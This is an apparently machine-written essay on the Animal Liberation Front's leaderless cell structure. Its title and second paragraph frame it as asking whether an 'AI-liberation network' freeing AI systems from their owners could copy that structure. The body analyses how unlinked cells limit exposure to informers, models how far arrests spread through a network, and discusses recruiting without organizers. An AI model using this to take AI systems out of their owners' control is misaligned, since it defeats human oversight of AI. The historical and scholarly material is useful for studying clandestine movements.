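# The Animal Liberation Front's leaderless structure, and whether an AI-liberation network could copy it

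## What the Animal Liberation Front is and where its structure came from

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) is a name that people use when they break the law to take animals from laboratories and farms, or to damage the property of businesses that profit from animals. The name first appeared in Britain in 1976, and activists in some forty countries have since used it. The ALF has no membership list and no one in command. Anyone who follows its short published guidelines, which set out its aims and limits, may carry out an action in the ALF's name without asking permission or knowing anyone else who has done so.

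People have acted under the ALF's name for half a century, despite long prison sentences and heavy police attention, and activists with other causes have copied its leaderless structure. People who want to free AI systems from their owners might try to copy it too. Whether it would help them depends partly on how it came about, because the ALF's founders do not seem to have designed it in advance.

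### What people do under the name

Most ALF actions are small. *Keep Fighting* (Wicklund, 1996) interviews three men who had served as the ALF's press officer in Britain, explaining its actions to journalists. One of them, Robin Webb, described an ordinary night of broken windows at butchers' shops and betting shops, glued locks, painted slogans, and animals taken from the back yards of people who mistreated them. He estimated that there were at least 15 to 20 actions a night across the country. Nobody can check that figure, and a press officer has an interest in giving a high one, though Webb also said that a great many people act without telling the press office.

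Laboratory break-ins and arson are rarer and do far more damage. *Against All Odds* (Roberts, 1986), a history of the British movement by a supporter who had lost patience with its militants, counts more than 400 raids against animal experimentation in twelve years. The raiders removed nearly 6,000 animals and damaged several million pounds' worth of property. These totals include raids by other groups as well as the ALF.

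Webb said these actions were meant to get particular animals out and find them homes, and to make the business of using animals too expensive through the cost of new equipment, higher insurance premiums and better security. Raiders have also taken evidence. In May 1984, American activists took videotapes from a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers had recorded their own experiments on monkeys. Roberts credits the film made from those tapes with helping to close the laboratory.

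The two purposes compete for the same volunteers. Ronnie Lee, the best known of the ALF's founders, told Wicklund that rescue was often a poor use of people's time because the laboratory only had to pay for new animals, while the rescuers then had dogs to look after instead of campaigns to run. He even said that animals "get in the way of animal liberation". In a later interview for Species Unite's *Animal Rights Legend*, he recalled that the press first called the activists heroes and later called them terrorists, but that they kept trying to cost the companies as much as they could.

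The ALF takes direct action, which means that people intervene themselves instead of asking an authority to act. Direct action can be secret or illegal, but it doesn't have to be. Hunt saboteurs, for example, take direct action when they stand between a hunt and a fox, and the ALF's founders started out among them.

### From the Band of Mercy to the ALF

Lee became a vegetarian in 1970, at 19, and began joining animal protection societies a couple of years later. He concluded that they had spent a century writing to members of parliament and collecting signatures, and that most of what they opposed was getting worse. He moved on to the Hunt Saboteurs Association, whose members disrupted hunts in the field, for instance by laying false scents for the hounds. Cub hunting pushed him further. Riders surrounded a wood while the hounds killed the young foxes inside it, so the saboteurs had no chase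 to disrupt and could only stand and watch.

So in 1972 Lee and a few others began damaging vehicles at the hunt kennels the night before a hunt, so that it could not set out. They called themselves the Band of Mercy and had about six members. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), a study of why militant groups limit their own violence, names Cliff Goodman as the other leading founder. It also reports a further grievance, that the saboteurs' commitment to non-violence sometimes made them an easy target for hunt supporters with fewer scruples.

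The Band of Mercy moved quickly to larger targets. In November 1973 its members twice set fire to a laboratory that the drug company Hoechst was building at Milton Keynes. Roberts puts the damage at more than £45,000. In June 1974 they destroyed a seal-hunting boat on the east coast, and later that summer they raided suppliers of laboratory animals eight times. In one raid they took half a dozen guinea pigs from a farm in Wiltshire, and the owner, fearing more raids, closed the business.

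The Band also issued communiqués, the activists' term for anonymous statements that claim an action and give the reasons for it. The Talon Conspiracy, an online archive of movement publications, dates the Band's first press statement to November 1973, so the practice is older than the ALF.

In 1974 security staff spotted Lee and Goodman at Oxford Laboratory Animal Colonies, a supplier near Bicester, and police surrounded the place and arrested both men. The following year a court sentenced each to three years in prison, and each served one. The two arrests more or less stopped the Band of Mercy, as the remaining members did not carry on. In prison, Lee began to think that this kind of action was finished.

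Publicity from the trial drew people to the cause, and so did a separate rescue in 1975, when Mike Huskisson took two beagles from smoking experiments at the chemical company ICI. When Lee left prison in 1976, he was surprised to find many people who wanted to do what he had done. Goodman gave up animal rights activism, but in June 1976 the remaining members of the Band of Mercy joined with a couple of dozen newcomers, about 30 people in all, and took the name Animal Liberation Front. Lee wanted a new name because "Band of Mercy" did not mention animals and sounded religious, and his reasons did not concern the group's structure.

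### From one circle of activists to an open name

The ALF of 1976 seems to have been an ordinary group whose members knew one another and kept each other in line. Roberts tells of raiders who found a large sum of money in an office and tore the notes in half rather than take them to pay for more raids, so that nobody could think they were thieves. When another activist stamped on a pair of reading glasses that belonged to a breeder of laboratory animals, his companions told him off severely. Around 1979 the activists quarrelled over the use of fire, and ALF policy turned against arson and then back in favour of it. The policy could hardly have changed like that among strangers who never spoke.

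The group was also still vulnerable to arrests. In late 1977 and early 1978 the courts jailed half a dozen of its most active members. Several others became frightened, and Roberts writes of a "crippling effect" that lasted until well into 1979.

Busher and colleagues write that the ALF has always worked through cells, each made up of the few people, or sometimes the one person, who carry out an action. That may be true of the raids, since half a dozen people can break into a building more quietly than thirty. But in the early years the raiders seem to have come from one circle of acquaintances, rather than being anybody who chose to use the ALF's name.

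The change shows up between 1979 and 1981. In March 1979 a group calling itself the American ALF took five animals from New York University Medical Centre, and on Christmas night a Dutch ALF took 12 beagles from a laboratory at Zeist. Scottish and Canadian actions followed in 1981. Roberts reports these actions but doesn't explain how the name spread, so some of the new groups may well have been in touch with people in Britain.

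Better evidence comes from critics inside the movement. The Northern Animal Liberation League was a regional group in north-west England that believed in mass raids. More than 200 people took part in its 1980 raid on the Babraham research institute, mainly to photograph what was inside. Some of its organizers disliked how the ALF worked, and in May 1981 the League wrote to the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a long-established society against experiments on live animals, to object to "six or eight individuals creeping about and intent on doing their own thing". That letter seems to be the earliest dated trace of the ALF as people now describe it. But in it the League complained only of small groups going their own way and didn't say that anyone could join in. The word "decentralised" is Roberts's, from five years later. Roberts adds that some ALF members took the complaint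 as a fair description of what they wanted.

By the time of Wicklund's interviews, the description of the ALF as leaderless was complete. Lee said that no one person organized what the ALF did, and Webb said that the ALF "is not an organization" and that anyone could act within its policy and claim the result. Both men had reasons to deny that it had leaders. Prosecutors had cast Lee as the ALF's "General" at the trial that ended in his ten-year sentence, and Webb held a post that had already led to prison for two predecessors. The League's complaint is stronger evidence because the League was not defending anybody.

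### Leaderless resistance

Scholars call this kind of arrangement leaderless resistance, in which separate cells or individuals act for a shared cause without taking orders or reporting to anyone. Garfinkel, in *Leaderless resistance today*, a 2003 study of militant movements, objects to applying the term to any secret organization that has cells. By his definition, there must be no two-way link between those who act and anyone above them. Many hierarchical organizations use cells, but those cells receive instructions and send back reports, so an informer who rises high enough can follow the links. An informer in a leaderless cell can betray its members but has no chain of command to follow.

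Louis Beam, a white supremacist and Ku Klux Klan member, popularized the term "leaderless resistance." *Extremism in America*, a reference work by the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors hate groups, describes him as generally considered the idea's first important proponent. He wrote his essay on it in 1983 and republished it in February 1992. Beam argued that a pyramid-shaped organization endangers its own members when its enemy is a modern state, because surveillance reveals the chain of command and infiltrators can then destroy the whole organization. He thought independent cells would avoid this danger. He claimed they need no orders, because people with the same outlook will respond to events in much the same way. Garfinkel's point about news coverage makes this claim a little more plausible, since a widely reported action shows sympathizers what to imitate without anyone having to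 send them a message.

In *Leaderless Resistance* (1992), Beam credited the idea to Colonel Ulius Louis Amoss, an anti-communist who ran a private intelligence business in Baltimore, and dated Amoss's first writing on it to 17 April 1962. Amoss had been thinking of a communist takeover of the United States, and Beam adapted the method for use against the federal government. *Louis Beam* (2010), the Southern Poverty Law Center's collection of his statements, includes the line: "Col. Amoss feared the Communists. This author fears the federal government." A scholarly article also titled *Leaderless Resistance* traces the practice on the American far right to the National Socialist Liberation Front and its leader Joseph Tommasi in the early 1970s, but credits Beam with the first full definition.

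The ALF did not get its structure from Beam. Its name had been in use for seven years when he wrote his essay, and the League's letter is two years older than the essay. Garfinkel writes that leaderless resistance became the standard strategy of the violent fringe of animal rights after Beam had popularized it, which suggests that the idea passed from white nationalists to animal activists, but the dates rule that out for the ALF. Amoss and Tommasi are early enough, but Lee mentions neither in his account of the founding, and no evidence connects them to the few dozen English hunt saboteurs and vegetarians involved. There is also no evidence that the ALF influenced Beam, who named Amoss as his source.

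Busher and colleagues report only one outside model for the cells, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), along with a wish to withstand police disruption. They say only that the cells are "said to have been" inspired by the IRA, and one of the two works they cite is a 1989 book by the journalist David Henshaw, whom the archivists of The Talon Conspiracy regard as an enemy of the movement. Even if the IRA did inspire the cells, it would not explain the absence of leaders, because the IRA was a structured organization with people in charge. Anarchism is a likelier source for that. Roberts saw anarchist ideas about people changing things for themselves, instead of through politicians, spreading in the ALF by the mid-1980s. Arrests had also stopped the activists in 1974 and nearly stopped them again in 1977 and 1978, so they would hardly have needed an outside theorist to tell them not to depend on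 a few leading members.

Copying from the ALF is much better documented. Environmental saboteurs have carried out arson and other property damage under the name Earth Liberation Front (ELF) since the early 1990s. On the ELF's website, members described their network as "Modeled after the Animal Liberation Front".

They copied more than cells. Both names have a clandestine side, the people who carry out actions in secret, and a public side, the people who speak, publish and raise money openly. In Britain the public side developed within a few years of the founding. Lee became press officer after his release from a second prison term in 1978, because reporters kept calling him anyway, and in 1982 Dave Nicholls started a Supporters Group to raise money for people under arrest. According to Garfinkel, some people use "leaderless resistance" to mean this division between open propaganda and secret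 sabotage. The stricter meaning is more useful, because a public side has offices, newsletters and named people who run them, whether or not the cells have leaders.

The public side can also be much larger than the underground side. British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 as an open campaign to close a single animal-testing company, Huntingdon Life Sciences. SHAC's organizers voiced support for illegal actions but denied taking part in them.

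## How a person becomes a member by acting

Unlike SHAC, the ALF has no organizers whom a volunteer could approach, so anyone who wants to act in its name has to rely on its guidelines, which take up less than half a page. Most published versions come with a sentence about who may count themselves as part of the ALF, so no official has to admit members.

### The guidelines

The wording of the guidelines has varied. Webb summarized ALF policy for Wicklund in an interview published in 1996. *Animal Liberation Front*, on the online encyclopedia SourceWatch, reproduces the text from an ALF website in 2009. Purdy (2016), in *August 2016 Scholar-Activist Spotlight with Will Hazlitt*, got another version from the North American Animal Liberation Press Office, which passes activists' messages to the media. Hazlitt, who answered for the office, said the guidelines "have changed in the past and may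 do so again", but did not say who changes them.

| Version | Exposing what happens to animals | Limit on harm | Who may use the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, in Wicklund (1996) | Not mentioned | Life should not be "threatened or endangered" | Anyone |
| ALF website, in SourceWatch (2009) | Through "non-violent" actions | "All necessary precautions" against harm | Vegetarians or vegans |
| Press office, in Purdy (2016) | Through actions, without the word "non-violent" | "All necessary precautions" against harm | Vegetarians or vegans |

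Webb was speaking "in brief", so he may have left out the clauses on exposure and diet. The diet clause was in print by 2004, when Steven Best and Anthony Nocella included the guidelines in their anthology *Terrorists or Freedom Fighters?* None of these versions restricts the ALF name to vegans.

The aim of economic damage covers anyone who profits "from the misery and exploitation of animals". Webb spoke more narrowly of property or equipment used in animal abuse, but he didn't keep to this strictly. One of the larger actions he described to Wicklund was a contamination hoax against Lucozade, a drink whose maker used animals in drug research. Nobody had contaminated anything, but Webb put the cost of the discarded drink at £6 million. The hoax destroyed no laboratory equipment, so it fits the later wording about profit much better than his own.

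Activists who release animals must also find them good homes where they can live out their natural lives, so somebody has to look after the animals for years after the raid. Webb also allowed release into the wild where appropriate. The two later versions leave this option out, although both list fur farms among the places to raid. One of the rescues Webb mentioned was of 30,000 to 40,000 snails from a snail farm, and it is unlikely that anyone found homes for them.

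The exposure clause concerns what people do to animals "behind locked doors". The raid for the University of Pennsylvania videotapes is an example of acting on it. Hazlitt did not explain why "non-violent" disappeared from this clause, but he told Purdy that nobody can commit violence against an inanimate object, so he may have thought the word unnecessary.

The limit on harm is the hardest clause to pin down, because people who speak about the ALF have understood it differently. The published text requires activists to take "all necessary precautions" against harming any animal or human, so the test is how careful they were. Webb's wording also rules out a dangerous act that happens to hurt nobody. In CBS News' *Interview With ALF Cell Member*, from 2005, a masked man considered only the result: if a human being is injured, "it cannot be an ALF or ELF action". If activists take every reasonable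 care and a guard still gets hurt, they have followed the published text, but on the masked man's reading their action was not an ALF action.

The 2009 version has a fifth guideline, which is to analyze the consequences of any proposed action. It reads more like advice than a limit, and Hazlitt's list doesn't include it.

Under the ALF's statement on membership, any group of vegetarians or vegans that acts according to the guidelines has "the right to regard themselves as part of" the ALF. The statement mentions only groups, though the same 2009 website described activists who work alone.

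### A test of acts

Under the ALF's rule, a person becomes a member by acting, and decides for themselves whether the action qualifies. Unlike a trade union, the ALF doesn't admit members or keep a list of them, so nobody can be expelled. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) draws a similar contrast between racist groups, which have hierarchies and membership requirements, and what it calls the ecoterror movement, which an activist can join simply by carrying out an illegal action on its behalf.

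Activists have not always defined membership this strictly. Rodney Coronado, who received a 57-month prison sentence over an arson at a Michigan State University animal laboratory, told The Reveille, Louisiana State University's student newspaper, that "Any person who believes in the tenets of ALF can be a member." By that definition, sympathizers who have never done anything would count, though under the guidelines they have no right to the name.

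People who deny that the ALF is an organization still tend to use the word "member". In *Opening the Cages with the ALF*, an interview with Jensen (2001), the activist David Barbarash said that the ALF "isn't really an organization", and soon afterwards that its members follow a strict code of nonviolence. *The ALF Primer*, a movement handbook that SourceWatch quotes, has a rule that anyone involved in physical violence "is not an ALF member". Under this rule, a violent person fails the test for membership without anyone expelling them, though someone still has to apply the test.

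Observers can therefore count the ALF's actions but not its members. Webb told Wicklund about an anonymous claim from two people who had driven around one night and broken the windows of eighty shops. Someone reading only the damage reports could easily have imagined a much larger group.

### Two people and some hens

Suppose two people who have never met an ALF activist take a dozen hens from a farm one night. They find homes for the hens and write to a newspaper to claim the rescue for the ALF.

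Going by the published wording, the rescuers gained the right to call themselves ALF when they carried out the rescue, and they used that right when they began to think of themselves as ALF. They didn't need the note, which came later. It is unclear whether they would still be ALF a year later if they had done nothing more.

Many people could dispute the pair's right to use the name. A friend might point out that one of them eats meat, which would disqualify the pair under the 2016 version but not under Webb's summary. But no committee exists to hear the objection, so the pair can ignore it.

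A press officer has more influence. Webb told Wicklund that when journalists asked him about an unclaimed action, he could say whether it fell within ALF policy and whether the ALF would claim it. This does not fit well with the idea that the person who acts is the only judge, because it gives one man some control over which acts the public hears described as the ALF's. Still, if Webb had disowned the hen rescue, the two rescuers could have gone out the next night and used the name again.

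A court could convict them without settling any of this. Webb himself said that activists who break into a laboratory and take the dogs are guilty of criminal damage and theft, and prosecutors could treat the hen rescue much the same way, whatever the two called themselves. If prosecutors could show who wrote the note, they could also use it as evidence of who took the hens and why. They would find it much harder to prove membership in any fuller sense, because there is no register to seize or recruiter to question.

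But prosecutors may not need to prove membership. At the trial that ended in Lee's ten-year sentence, the prosecution argued that his articles for the press office and the Supporters Group had encouraged people to cause damage. Lee told Wicklund that nearly all the evidence against him came from things he had written and published.

### "You are the ALF"

Webb concluded that the ALF "cannot be smashed" because anyone can join by acting. He said nobody could effectively infiltrate it or stop it, and ended: "You, each and every one of you: you are the ALF."

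The line appears to come from "Staying on Target and Going the Distance", an interview with Webb in issue 22 of *No Compromise*, an American animal-liberation magazine. The interview is undated but was online by June 2006. The line sounds like part of a speech, so he may have used it before. He had expressed the thought earlier, when he told Wicklund that the police can imprison people but "cannot imprison an ideal".

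If the ALF is whoever acts in its name, then almost by definition the police cannot abolish it through arrests, because the next person to act revives it. But that would be just as true if nobody acted for ten years, so it doesn't show that people will keep using the name. Lee remembered a lull after his trial, when the court had also imprisoned quite a few other activists, and activity picked up again only gradually. The claim about infiltration is weaker, since an informer can still betray a cell.

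"You are the ALF" makes more sense as an invitation than as a literal statement. Taken literally, it also contradicts the guidelines, because most people who read or heard it had presumably never raided anything and so had no right to the name yet.

### People who disagree

The open name may also help people who disagree work for the same cause. *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* (Joosse, 2007) argued that leaderless resistance lets people with clashing ideologies contribute to one campaign because they never have to settle their differences. Joosse studied the ELF and compared it with Earth First!, the radical environmental group the ELF grew out of.

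Joosse reprinted the article in his doctoral thesis, *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* (2014), where he describes how internal arguments brought Earth First! to a standstill. Dave Foreman and his friends founded the group in 1980 and wanted action to come before philosophy. But in the winter of 1981–82 the number of readers' letters in its journal rose from four an issue to 31, and the journal became a place for ideological disputes. At one meeting the facilitator turned every comment into a proposal, until the group had 23 to consider at once. Eventually the group split between people who wanted only to defend wilderness and people who also wanted to campaign for social justice, and Foreman left.

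ELF activists hold no meetings where they could fall out, and all they need to share is a wish to stop the destruction of nature. They can even read the name differently, some as initials and others as a reference to elves. Beam relied on people in leaderless cells having the same outlook. Joosse thinks nearly the opposite, that the structure makes a common outlook less necessary.

His explanation is plausible, but he infers it from the history of two groups and cannot show how many actions the ELF would have carried out with leaders. The totals are uncertain too. He cites an FBI official who linked the ELF to 600 crimes between 1996 and 2002, but notes that the FBI consistently conflated the ELF and the ALF. The people police caught provide better support. Craig Marshall, who went to prison for firebombing a car dealership, said that when he was growing up his politics "weren't so much pro-environment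 as anti-authority".

The argument fits the ALF less well because of the diet clause, which the ELF's guidelines lack. Earth First! was proud to include both vegans and people who guided hunting trips. A hunting guide could act as the ELF without breaking its guidelines, but not as the ALF. Some environmentalists wouldn't want to act as the ALF anyway, because they think activists damage ecosystems by releasing exotic animals into the wild.

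Vegetarians and vegans still disagree about a great deal. Robin Lane, another of the press officers in Wicklund, said that many of them change their diet for their health rather than for ethical reasons. Lane had helped set up an anarchist group. Webb sat on a Christian council for animal welfare and had served for nearly three years on the governing council of the RSPCA, Britain's oldest animal welfare society.

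*'They Clearly Now See the Link'* (1985), Philip Windeatt's interviews with British militants, gives more examples. His interviewees were all vegetarian or vegan. Kim Stallwood of the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection wanted civil disobedience at Conservative Party offices, while Dick Course of the League Against Cruel Sports thought that even the expression "animal liberation" harmed the cause at elections. Their disagreement suggests that people who share a diet can still disagree about much else, and that a structure without meetings could be as useful to animal activists as to environmentalists. But both men worked for open organizations, so it isn't evidence that the ALF brought such people together.

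Joosse's argument therefore probably holds for the ALF in a weaker form. Nobody checks what the raiders eat, either, so the diet clause keeps out only meat-eaters who take the guidelines seriously.

### No one to speak for the members

Because anyone can become a member by acting, nobody can say what the ALF's members think, or even who is sincere. Joosse points out that someone who wants revenge or an insurance payout can use the ELF's name as easily as an environmentalist can, and the same is true of the ALF's name. The press offices can't resolve such doubts. Hazlitt told Purdy that his office could not speak for the ALF, because the people who act in its name are anonymous and completely unknown to the office.

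This problem led to the masked man's interview with CBS. On 30 September 2005 he telephoned a producer of *60 Minutes*, the network's current affairs programme, and said he belonged to an active ALF cell. He had heard that the programme had interviewed Jerry Vlasak, a doctor who spoke for several radical animal rights groups and had publicly advocated assassinating researchers. He wanted to make clear that the ALF attacked property, not people. On 18 October he and a silent companion met the correspondent Ed Bradley in New York and let CBS film the conversation but not record his voice.

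When Bradley asked about Vlasak, the man replied that Vlasak did not have "the support of the ALF". He said he did not know who had put Vlasak in that position, but "It wasn't us, the ALF." Yet he had already said that "No one person can speak for the whole movement", that he could represent at least one cell, and that cells do not want to know one another. So he could report that his own cell rejected Vlasak, but he had no way to find out what the others thought.

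CBS News could not establish that the man its transcript labels "ALF cell leader" belonged to the ALF. He described himself as "one person in the movement". As proof, he described a raid on Marshall Farms, a breeder of laboratory animals in New York State, in which activists took 33 beagles and 11 ferrets. CBS confirmed that there had been a break-in there in December 2001. But the local press and animal rights publications had reported it, and the state police would not release their report, so his knowledge of the raid proved little.

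The masked man pointed to the text, telling Bradley that "The ALF guidelines speak for themselves." He was right on the main point, because no published version would allow someone to assassinate a researcher and claim it for the ALF. But the guidelines apply to actions, and Vlasak had only talked. They didn't bar him from talking about the ALF on television, and the masked man had no more authority to stop him than anyone else.

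## Why one arrest need not expose the other cells

The masked man told CBS that ALF cells do not want to know one another. Their ignorance protects them, because activists who talk to the police can name only the people they know. Police usually investigate a secret group by tracing contacts between its members, and cells that have no contact with one another leave very little to trace.

### Links that police can follow

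Investigators call this method network analysis. They draw each person as a point and each contact between two people as a line, then look for people with unusually many lines and for people they had not known about. Garfinkel's example of its success is Yves Godard, a French colonel who mapped the Algerian resistance between 1955 and 1957. Godard relied on informants and torture, and he ended the bombing campaign.

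A conventional underground group creates many such links. Garfinkel lists money, training, command, supplies and recruitment. If police arrest one member, they can try to find out who gave the orders and who paid the rent, and each person they identify has further links. Garfinkel points out that many of these links exist to sustain the organization rather than to carry out attacks. In his view, movements that use leaderless resistance can do without them because such movements are ideologies, not organizations. A new ALF cell doesn't need anyone to train or pay it to break a butcher's window, and it can take its aims from the guidelines.

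Garfinkel adds that each participant needs to act only once. Someone who never acts again has no later partners for the police to trace. He also doubts that police could identify future activists by what people read online, since journalists and students download the same militant pamphlets.

This applies only to links between cells. An informer can still betray his own cell, and the ALF's public side has its own links.

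Garfinkel quotes Malcolm Sparrow, who studied network analysis in criminal investigations, on whom the police should arrest first. Sparrow argued that removing a central person does lasting damage only if nobody else can easily do that person's job, so the best targets are both central and hard to replace. Most people who act as the ALF are neither central nor hard to replace. The British press officer was fairly central, but Webb took the job even after two previous press officers had gone to prison. A vet who treated stolen animals for several cells would be a better target, because the cells could not easily find another.

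### How far one exposure spreads

Suppose 40 activists form ten cells of four, and nobody knows anyone outside their own cell. One who became an informer could expose three of the other 39, or about 8%. If all 40 knew one another, he could expose all 39. To catch everyone in the ten cells, the police would need an informer or a lucky lead in each one.

Real cells are seldom so separate. Two activists may have met at a demonstration, or one person may have worked with two cells. Let R stand for the average number of further cells that police reach from each cell they expose. The first cell leads them to R more, those lead to R × R more, and so on, which gives an expected total of

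1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) cells, as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.2 the expected total is 1.25 cells, so most of the time the police get no further than the cell they started with. At R = 0.8 it is 5 cells, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. A few extra links therefore expose many more cells when the cells are already closely connected than when they are well separated. At R = 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the police may keep finding cells until none are left.

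The formula assumes a network so large that police rarely arrive at the same cell twice. In a network of ten cells, the total can't go above ten. The formula also gives an average, and individual cases vary widely. Even at R = 0.8, at least a fifth of exposed cells lead police to no other cells, while a few long chains of arrests raise the average. Nobody can measure R for the ALF, because nobody knows how many cells there are.

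An organizer whom somebody in every cell knows makes each arrest more dangerous as the movement grows. Suppose that whenever police expose a first cell, they have a one-in-five chance of identifying the organizer and, through the organizer, all the other cells. The expected number of exposed cells is then 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8, in a network of ten cells, and 1 + 0.2 × 99, or 20.8, in a network of a hundred. Without an organizer, and with R at 0.2, it stays at 1.25 however many cells there are. The danger exists even if the organizer never talks, because police may learn enough from phone or bank records.

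Friends and relatives can link cells too. Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, give the example of the Provisional IRA, which adopted cells in the 1970s to improve its security. But family and neighbourhood ties ran across the cells, and many outsiders knew who belonged. They also note that activists cannot forget people they have already met, and tend to meet at the same protests and sometimes in the same prisons. The ALF's early raiders probably had such links, since they seem to have come from one circle of acquaintances.

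### Replacing the people who are lost

Separate cells limit how many people one arrest exposes, but they do not prevent the first arrest. If an activist has a constant 5% chance of arrest at each action, the chance of completing 20 actions without arrest is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of having been arrested passes 50% at the fourteenth action.

If 40 people each set out to do five actions a year, the movement would lose about nine of them in the first year. Without newcomers, about 11 would be left after five years. The movement therefore lasts only if new people replace those it loses, even if no prisoner ever names anyone. The 5% risk per action is only an illustration, and the real risk must be very different for gluing a lock than for breaking into a laboratory.

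Acting only once, as Garfinkel discusses, limits each person's risk but doesn't prevent arrests across the movement. If 200 people each carry out one action with a 5% risk of arrest, the police can still expect to make ten arrests. The movement doesn't lose experienced activists who planned to act again, but it has to find a new volunteer for every action.

Garfinkel wrote that a group like the ALF could have no members for long periods, until one or two people discovered the old writings and acted on them. Most secret groups can't recruit this way. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) cites a study of the Red Brigades, the Italian left-wing militants, in which 70% of recruits already had at least one friend inside. Recruiting through friends creates links that police can follow. The ALF's membership rule removes the need for a recruiter, but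 we can't infer from it how many people actually start without one.

Secrecy may also mean fewer recruits. *Localism as Secrecy* (2020), a study of how people from different regions joined the Islamic State (ISIS), recommends that governments push such groups into secrecy, because small hidden cells attract fewer followers. This applies to the ALF only to the extent that newcomers need to meet someone before joining.

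The British suffragettes provide some evidence on the other side. Crossley and colleagues used a Home Office list of 1,214 people tried for suffragette activity between 1906 and 1914. About 69% appeared in court only once. In the early years suffragettes broke the law to go to prison and win publicity, but in 1913 and 1914 they turned to arson and bombing and tried to avoid arrest. Even then, 77% of defendants were in court for the first time. So a movement can become more secret and still bring in new people. But someone new to the courts may have belonged to the movement for years, and the suffragettes could draw volunteers from a large public organization.

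### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

A group with no links between its members should be the safest, but it could hardly do anything that takes more than one person. Researchers call this the secrecy-efficiency trade-off, and several have tried to work out which kind of network best balances the two.

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2008), in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks*, treated the trade-off between secrecy and sharing information as a bargaining problem from game theory. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that this approach scores each network on secrecy and on how easily members can share information, then multiplies the two scores to find the best network. When police are unlikely to detect messages, the best network is one in which everyone is in touch with everyone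 else. When detection is more likely, the best network is a star, in which one central person is in touch with all the others, who are not in touch with one another.

Forty people who are all in touch with one another have 780 links. A star of the same size, in which everyone is linked only to a central organizer, has 39, and no two members are more than two steps apart. But the organizer's capture could expose everyone. The star came out best only because Lindelauf and colleagues assumed that police were equally likely to discover any member. When they made the risk depend on a person's position in the network, the best arrangement looked more like a set of connected cells.

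They considered only networks in which every member can reach every other, directly or through other members. The result therefore applies to groups that have to coordinate. It does not show whether the ALF's structure is a good one, because ten unlinked cells are not a network of this kind.

A related paper from the same university, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), found that networks that balance secrecy and information hold up well when police capture their best-connected members. Its real examples were the group behind the Bali bombing and a New York heroin ring. If so, police may find few people in such networks who pass Sparrow's test.

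*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) gives another reason why members might share information. Sharing helps a criminal group sustain the cooperation it needs, but also makes the group more vulnerable to the police. In the paper's model, the best compromise can be either a hierarchy or a set of cells.

Gutfraind (2009) included unlinked cells in *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks*. He assumed that each captured person exposes each of his contacts with the same probability, and that those contacts may then expose theirs. He defined a network's resilience as the average share of the other members who escape. Its efficiency depends on how many steps separate each pair of people, and a pair with no route between them adds nothing.

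For the 40 activists in ten unlinked cells, resilience is 36/39, or 0.92, even if τ is 1, meaning that every captured person exposes every contact. Their efficiency is only 3/39, or 0.08, because each activist can reach just three of the other 39. A single star of 40 would have an efficiency of about 0.53, but its resilience at τ = 1 would be zero.

The low efficiency score of 0.08 matters only for work that needs more than one cell. Four people can take hens from a farm without any link to the other 36 people in the network. But the Northern Animal Liberation League could not have brought more than 200 people to Babraham through unconnected cells.

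Gutfraind also compared real networks, using a combined score that gave resilience slightly more weight than efficiency. The networks behind the 11 September attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings scored very well while τ stayed below about 0.2. Above that, captures spread through much of the network and the scores fell quickly, much as the expected number of exposed cells rises sharply when R approaches 1. Among six designs for a network of 180 people, star-shaped cells with some links between them scored best in his model, and star-shaped cells with no links between them scored almost as well.

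The model is greatly simplified. Every contact is equally dangerous, every member is equally likely to be caught first, and nobody new joins. Its results also depend on how much weight is given to efficiency and resilience. When Gutfraind gave efficiency slightly more weight and the risk was high, the best version of most designs was a network in which everyone was in contact with everyone else, because protection would have sacrificed too much efficiency. He compared this to non-violent movements that organize openly under severe repression because openness helps them recruit.

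The criminologist Carlo Morselli and colleagues argued in 2007 that how much exposure a group should accept depends on how soon it needs results. They compared drug traffickers, who accept more exposure because they want money quickly, with the 11 September hijackers' network, whose ideological aim could wait. Crossley and colleagues doubt that the difference is so clear, because political movements also need money and sometimes have to respond quickly to opponents. But the argument fits most ALF actions fairly well, since a cell that has doubts about a farm can usually come back another month.

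Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, studied a group in Montreal. For two years, police seized its shipments but left the traffickers free to gather more evidence against them. The network became less centralized under this pressure. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, usually considered a strength, may have led to a worse collapse. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones add that the traffickers blamed one another for the losses and became reckless in trying to make up for them. Decentralizing so late probably helped little, because the police already knew many of the people involved.

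In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni (2026) tested the trade-off between efficiency and security by simulating drug gangs that favored one or the other, based on a police investigation in Naples. When police made one round of arrests, taking 10% of each gang's members, 49% of the efficient gangs survived all five simulated years, against 17% of the secure ones. When police arrested 60%, hardly any gangs survived, though the secure ones did slightly better.

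The results changed when Manzi and Calderoni assumed that police act against secure gangs less often and later. Secure gangs then survived more often at every level of arrests except the lowest. Their advantage came from avoiding the police, since they were generally worse at recovering from the same arrests. But about 97% of the simulated gangs that collapsed did so because they could no longer make enough money. An ALF cell doesn't have to make a profit, so it could probably be more secretive than a drug gang and still survive.

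The suffragette records are a rare test of the theory on a protest movement. Crossley and colleagues linked people who had appeared in court together. In each earlier phase, defendants were linked to an average of 40 to 92 others, and more than 90% belonged to one connected network. In 1913 and 1914, the average fell to nine and the share to 52%, with many small, separate clusters. They see a resemblance to leaderless resistance but find no sign that anyone planned the structure.

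The change may look larger than it was. When suffragettes wanted to be caught, the police arrested them in big groups, so the earlier court sessions produced many links. Later, the police might have caught only one of several friends who acted together. The main suffragette organization was also in a leadership crisis by then, which could have separated the groups whether or not they wanted more secrecy.

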